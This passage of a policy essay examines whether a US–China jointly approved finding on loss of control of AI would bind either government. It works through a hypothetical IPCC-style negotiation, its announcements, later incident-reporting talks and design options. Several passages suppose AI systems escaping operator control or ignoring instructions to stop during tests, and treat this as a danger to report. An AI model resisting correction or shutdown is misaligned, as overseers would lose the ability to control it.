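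By December 5 neither government had published a date, a list of participants or a result. Officials may have met in private. Washington could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, given what Bessent had said beforehand, although the Chinese account of that meeting doesn't mention the dialogue. The round was most likely delayed, perhaps only briefly, since Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

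### Has either government affirmed a finding on loss of control?

Only the Bletchley Declaration comes close to a finding on loss of control that both governments have affirmed. Both signed it, and neither has formally taken it back. But its sentence on control states only that risks "may" arise from "issues of control," so Trump can say he thinks they won't without contradicting it outright.

The later texts that both governments support are different in kind. In Lima they agreed on who should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to exchange views on risks, without naming any. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, they also agreed on a rule for military AI. A government can support all of these and still believe that nobody will ever lose control of an AI system.

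The more specific claims about loss of control are in texts that only one of the two governments has supported, or that neither had to approve. Of the two, only the United States signed the Seoul statement, and only China backed the second AI Safety Report. Backing the report did not mean agreeing with each finding. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the two governments had not yet agreed on what severe loss of control is. Officials would need at least a working definition before they could approve a finding about it.

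## Whether a jointly approved AI risk finding would bind either government

The United States and China have never approved a finding on loss of control of AI under anything like the IPCC's rules, so the example below is hypothetical, including the meeting, the approved sentence and its later uses. It shows where the political weight of such a finding might come from and how a government could escape it.

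### A hypothetical sentence

Suppose that in 2027 the two governments ask ten scientists from each country to write a short report on loss of control. Officials then meet for three days to approve a one-sentence finding. They follow the IPCC's rules, so the scientists check every proposed wording against their report, and nothing passes without both delegations' consent.

The authors' draft reads, "Without better safeguards, advanced AI systems are likely to escape their operators' control within ten years." The American delegates want "could" instead of "are likely to." They point out that "likely" in an IPCC report means at least a 66 percent probability, and that the underlying report describes experts as deeply divided about the odds. Whatever the Americans' motive, the objection is a good one, because the draft makes a stronger claim than the report does.

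The Chinese delegates don't defend the stronger wording either, which is consistent with how both governments reacted in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump dismissed fears about humanity's survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering." At Incheon, island states and European governments resisted attempts to soften a finding, but in this meeting only the authors do.

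Authors do have some leverage. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) recount that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report, and became more cooperative when its authors threatened to resign. In the example, the authors give up "likely" and the ten-year date. In return they ask for a statement about the methods developers use to keep systems under control. The statement comes from the best-supported chapter of their report, and neither delegation can find fault with it.

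The delegates still have to name the technology. Trump wants all US documents to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI," according to The Korea Times. They avoid both terms and approve this sentence:

> Highly capable autonomous systems could act in ways that their operators cannot correct or stop, and no existing method can reliably rule this out.

The delegates spent most of their time on the verb "could", but they conceded more in the part of the sentence about existing methods. The part with "could" adds little to the Bletchley Declaration, in which both governments wrote that risks "may arise" from problems of control. The part about existing methods adds much more. It describes the present, the authors can document it, and it is hard to reconcile with a company's assurance that its newest model is safe.

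Translation could reopen the argument. Chinese editions of IPCC reports translate "likely" as *kěnéng*, which in everyday Chinese also means "may" or "possibly." If the Chinese text of the finding used *kěnéng* for "could," someone who knew the IPCC's vocabulary would read it as "likely," the stronger claim that both delegations had rejected.

### After the approval

Before the session closes, the American delegation could read out a non-endorsement statement modeled on the one from 2018. That statement concerned a long summary, so the United States never had to name a finding it rejected. If the AI finding were a single sentence, the United States would have to reject that claim or leave it unchallenged. If it rejected a finding that no existing method can rule out the danger, a reporter could ask which method the government thinks would.

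The two governments then announce the result separately, as they did after Xi's visit in September 2026, and neither quotes the sentence. The White House fact sheet describes a successful exchange on "super intelligence" and praises American companies for their safety testing. The Chinese government announces an agreement that AI must always remain under human control, which turns a finding about a danger into a principle about conduct.

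A year later, officials are negotiating over which incidents each country must report to the other. China wants to include cases where a model ignores an instruction to stop during a company's internal tests. Its negotiator quotes the finding and argues that if no method can rule out such behavior, both governments need to hear about early examples. The American negotiator replies that her government never endorsed the finding and that a model in a test environment is not an "autonomous system."

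Then she uses the finding herself. Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, and nobody can correct or stop every copy. She asks why Beijing encourages this if it believes the finding. They settle on a narrower rule that requires each country to report a failed shutdown if the model has affected computers outside the company testing it.

The table applies the four questions about political commitment to each step.

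| Step | Can a government deny the finding without a visible reversal? | Can others cite it? | Does a follow-up process start? | Does policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Not easily, though "could" lets either government call the danger remote | Yes, against both | No | No |
| American statement | The United States can, but it has to disown a specific claim; China has no such statement | Yes, though less effectively against the United States | No | No |
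| Separate announcements | Each can fall back on its own version | Yes, but few people know the wording | No | No |
| Talks on incidents | The United States repeats its disclaimer but also has to argue about what the sentence means | Both governments do | The talks were already under way | Slightly, and they might have agreed on the same rule anyway |

In this example, the finding has an effect only because the governments already had something to negotiate. The separate announcements may weaken the finding more than the American disclaimer does, because the disclaimer draws attention to the sentence.

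### The case that it would bind

Many people who have worked on IPCC assessments would expect a larger effect. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest assessment and "therefore have full ownership of its contents." De Pryck and Hulme describe a general expectation that governments can't question an approved summary in other international forums, and quote other researchers on the "perceived binding force" of such texts.

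The refusal to welcome the 1.5°C report at Katowice is evidence against that expectation, but the expectation might hold better with only two governments. If the United States and China approved a sentence between themselves, outsiders would know who had agreed to it, whereas they have to guess with an IPCC summary. A president who later called the danger imaginary would contradict his own government, and journalists could show this by printing the two statements together.

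A joint finding would also weaken the argument, used by opponents of regulation in both countries, that warnings about AI serve the rival country. Trump treated such warnings as a plot to help China. According to ABC News, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook" aimed at containing China. Opponents would find it harder to dismiss a warning as the rival's propaganda if their own government had approved it, and harder still to claim that the rival doesn't believe it.

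Officials and legislators who want stricter rules could use a jointly approved finding. It would not win the argument in either country, but it would be difficult to ignore. A senator proposing mandatory tests for new models could cite it, much as the Environmental Protection Agency cited American acceptance of climate assessments in 2009. In China, an official might find it safer to quote a sentence that Beijing had approved than a warning from an American company.

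Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University makes a more modest version of this case. She told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the leaders only needed to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes Xi as saying at the summit that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI." The danger of misuse by other people is easier to acknowledge than the danger of a system its own developer can't stop, so the hypothetical sentence would go further than the leaders did.

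AI governance researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis have argued that "shared scientific understanding" was a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes in a review of treaty proposals. Their report for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended that governments be deeply involved in a UN assessment of AI. They wrote that such involvement could, as in the IPCC, give scientific conclusions political legitimacy and strengthen policymakers' will to act. But shared understanding does not guarantee progress. Governments have shared an understanding of climate change for decades without cutting emissions as fast as their own goals require.

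The negotiation might be worth having even if nobody cited the result. According to Geden (2025), part of the value of an IPCC assessment comes from the discussions, as well as from the text they produce. If delegates argued for three days over the word "could", each government would learn which claims the other is willing to make in public and which the other's delegates must first clear with their capital. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, already includes losing control of AI agents among the risks the two countries share, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). But he was speaking as a scholar, and American officials would learn more from hearing Chinese delegates defend the point under instructions from their government.

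### The case that it would not

De Pryck and Hulme also supply evidence for the skeptics. They conclude that approval of key scientific findings "does not mean that governments accept them," and give the American statement of 2018 as an example. The United States faced no consequences for that statement, and there is little reason to think that China could penalize it for a similar statement on AI.

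A visible reversal may also do a leader very little harm. In September 2026 Trump called existential fears about AI a conspiracy, and by the end of the month he had agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. He didn't have to withdraw the remark to do so. A politician who can take two apparently contradictory positions in one month can probably also tolerate a sentence that his delegation approved the year before.

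The next American president would find it even easier to disregard a joint finding. One approved in 2027 would be at most two years old when the new administration took office, and that administration could treat it as a product of the old one. China changes leaders less often, but its government can stop using a phrase without announcing a change.

The more serious objection is that the two countries may be racing for reasons other than disagreement about the danger. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported before the September summit that experts expected neither leader to accept a slowdown, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for one. Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins." Each government could fully believe the hypothetical sentence and still fear that if it stopped alone, the other would build the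 same systems.

Bessent has already made a similar argument. After the Shenzhen summit in November, he said the leaders' understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition," according to AsiaOne. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who holds that view can accept a finding that AI is hard to control and use it as a reason to move faster.

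This objection is convincing about a slowdown, because no approved sentence would persuade either government to give up a technology it considers decisive. It is less convincing about measures that would not affect how fast either country develops AI, such as reporting incidents or sharing methods for testing models. Before any joint finding existed, both governments said they wanted some of these measures, so a finding could help officials argue about details such as what counts as an incident.

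### What changes when the subject is AI

The IPCC depends heavily on the possibility that an objector will be isolated, as Saudi Arabia was in Madrid in 1995. A meeting of two governments has no majority to isolate an objector, and either government could block the finding by refusing a sentence. The approved text would therefore probably be weaker than one from a larger group. It would also be easier to attribute to each government, because the finding required both governments' consent.

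Including Britain, the European Union or Singapore would put some pressure on an objector. It would also let the United States and China stay quiet while others argued, as China apparently did at Katowice. For a finding meant to commit those two governments, a meeting of just the two seems preferable.

The lack of a treaty body is a clearer weakness. At the UNFCCC, negotiators could return to the 1.5°C report year after year, and they eventually put its numbers into agreed decisions. AI has no equivalent body. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that even the UN's new scientific panel on AI has no plenary of governments to set its rules or approve its reports. According to Oweke, the bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel's work, while developed countries opposed any channel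 for government influence. The resulting arrangement gives the panel's experts independence, but it also lets governments say that the findings are not theirs.

Governments might bargain less over a finding if no treaty body is waiting to use it. The IPCC's early history gives this idea limited support. For its first assessment in 1990, the working group on physical science got its summary approved at a three-day meeting with delegates from 35 countries, which accounts cited by Hughes describe as collegial. Governments then met to approve an overview that also covered impacts and responses. That session ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

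The climate convention did not exist at the time of either meeting, so its absence does not explain why one was calmer than the other. Governments argued much harder once the text concerned what countries might have to do. A finding that AI systems could escape control might be easier to approve than one about which systems developers should stop building, whether or not a treaty body existed.

Evidence is harder to check for AI than for climate science. An IPCC author can point to published studies when a delegate challenges a sentence. For AI, the Carnegie Endowment report notes that relying on peer-reviewed research would exclude the most current information, which AI companies hold privately. If the authors can't show their evidence, delegates can't check whether a sentence matches it, so calling the sentence "consistent with the report" would mean little. A government could also reject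 the finding later by claiming to have seen secret results that the authors hadn't.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that an IPCC-like body for AI would face pressure because leading developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. Oweke points out that four of the UN panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Excluding such experts would reduce the conflict of interest but would also leave out some of the people who know the newest systems best.

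Joint approval might be more informative when some research results are secret. Both governments can ask their own companies and intelligence services about results that the report's authors have not seen, so if both approve a finding, this suggests that neither has strong private evidence against it. The inference is weak, because a government might not have asked or might prefer to hide what it knows, but a report written by independent experts would not provide even this weak evidence.

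AI also changes much faster than governments usually approve scientific texts. Pouget and Dennis envisaged UN reports on AI in a cycle of several years, like the IPCC's. The UN panel is supposed to report annually, a task that The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls "monumental." Even a yearly report ages quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, draws on evidence from before December 2025. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, write that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up.

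A government can disown an old finding without admitting to a reversal by saying that it was true of last year's systems and that developers have since solved the problem. The wording "no existing method" is especially easy to dismiss in this way, because a new method would make the claim obsolete. But rapid change could also show sooner that a government was wrong to deny a finding. Governments may wait decades to see whether a climate projection was right, whereas the officials who approved a finding on AI might still be in office when a system ignored an instruction to stop.

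### Designs that might add force

Washington and Beijing could agree before the session on how they will receive the result. Governments at Katowice had to choose between "note" and "welcome" after they knew the report's contents, when each verb already helped some of them and hurt others. The two governments could promise to publish the approved sentence in full, in both languages, at the top of their announcements. This would have prevented the two incompatible announcements in the hypothetical case without committing either government to praise the text.

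*Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, a study by Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell for a planned body on antimicrobial resistance, reaches a related conclusion, that how governments will take up and act on findings should be considered early in a panel's design. The disadvantage is that delegates will be more careful about what a sentence contains if they know their leaders will have to print it.

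Banning disclaimers to avoid a repeat of 2018 would probably backfire. A delegation that can't state a reservation may refuse to approve the text or demand vaguer wording. The ban would also apply only during the session, since no rule of procedure can stop a president from publicly disowning a finding afterwards.

A more promising approach is to publish disclaimers prominently, not just in the minutes as in 2018. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that experts draft the UN panel's annual report and that a separate advisory council review it and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. A US–China version could require a government to place any reservation directly below the relevant sentence, specify which words it objects to and explain why.

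IPCC delegates try hard to avoid such footnotes, but the US and China may be less reluctant in a two-country meeting, where no other government would be present. An American president might even welcome a footnote that showed him standing up to China. Still, the footnote would have to contain an argument, and scientists in both countries could answer it.

A joint text could also pair the finding with a small follow-up duty, such as a meeting of technical experts within 30 days of any failed shutdown. The September agreement created an incident channel without a finding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on military AI will work. Sun's proposals include naming the responsible departments, deciding which incidents require notification, and holding regular discussions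 between officials and technical experts.

Steps like these give officials a reason to return to the finding after the leaders have lost interest. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the September summit emphasized working-level contacts to make stability between the two countries more durable. But a duty is a political matter, and delegates may draft it however they like. If they negotiate it in the same session as the finding, they can trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, and the authors lose some of their power to insist that the finding match the evidence. It would be safer to negotiate the two separately and publish them on the same day.

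The governments could also set a date for reviewing the sentence. A yearly review would suit the pace of AI development and oblige a new administration to take a position instead of forgetting the old one. The effect of a review depends on what happens if the two sides disagree. If the sentence lapses unless both renew it, either government can end it by doing nothing. A sentence that stands until both agree to change it may become outdated, and a government can refuse a correction to discredit the whole text. Keeping the old sentence, with its date and a note from the authors on what has changed, would be the better default.

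Under all these designs, the more a finding will burden a government later, the harder its delegates will fight over the wording. Hughes expects pressure on IPCC approval sessions to keep growing because the Paris Agreement relies on IPCC science to judge progress. De Pryck and Hulme write that government involvement can also make reports less relevant to policy.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* goes further and argues that the IPCC's consensus structure makes it vulnerable to governments that prefer conservative estimates. Governments are probably not the only cause of conservative estimates, since scientists who write by consensus also tend to be cautious. But if approving the hypothetical sentence had automatically obliged companies to report every failed shutdown, the American delegates would hardly have accepted the words "no existing method can reliably rule this out." They might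 have proposed "methods for controlling such systems continue to improve" instead. The scientists could not have objected that this was false, but it would have been of little use to anyone.

For that reason the follow-up step should commit the two governments to little, at least at first. A meeting of experts is less useful than a binding rule, but delegates are less likely to weaken a finding to avoid a meeting.

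Leaving some questions to experts who don't need government approval could also limit the damage. Pouget and Dennis recommend several complementary reports because no single one can be rigorous, current and acceptable to every government. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a major machine learning conference organize a process modeled on the IPCC. Experts in that process could publish the likelihood estimates that the delegates in the hypothetical meeting struck out. Washington and Beijing would then gain less by insisting on "could," because readers could compare the approved sentence with the experts' estimate. They would still gain something, since only the weaker sentence would have their approval.
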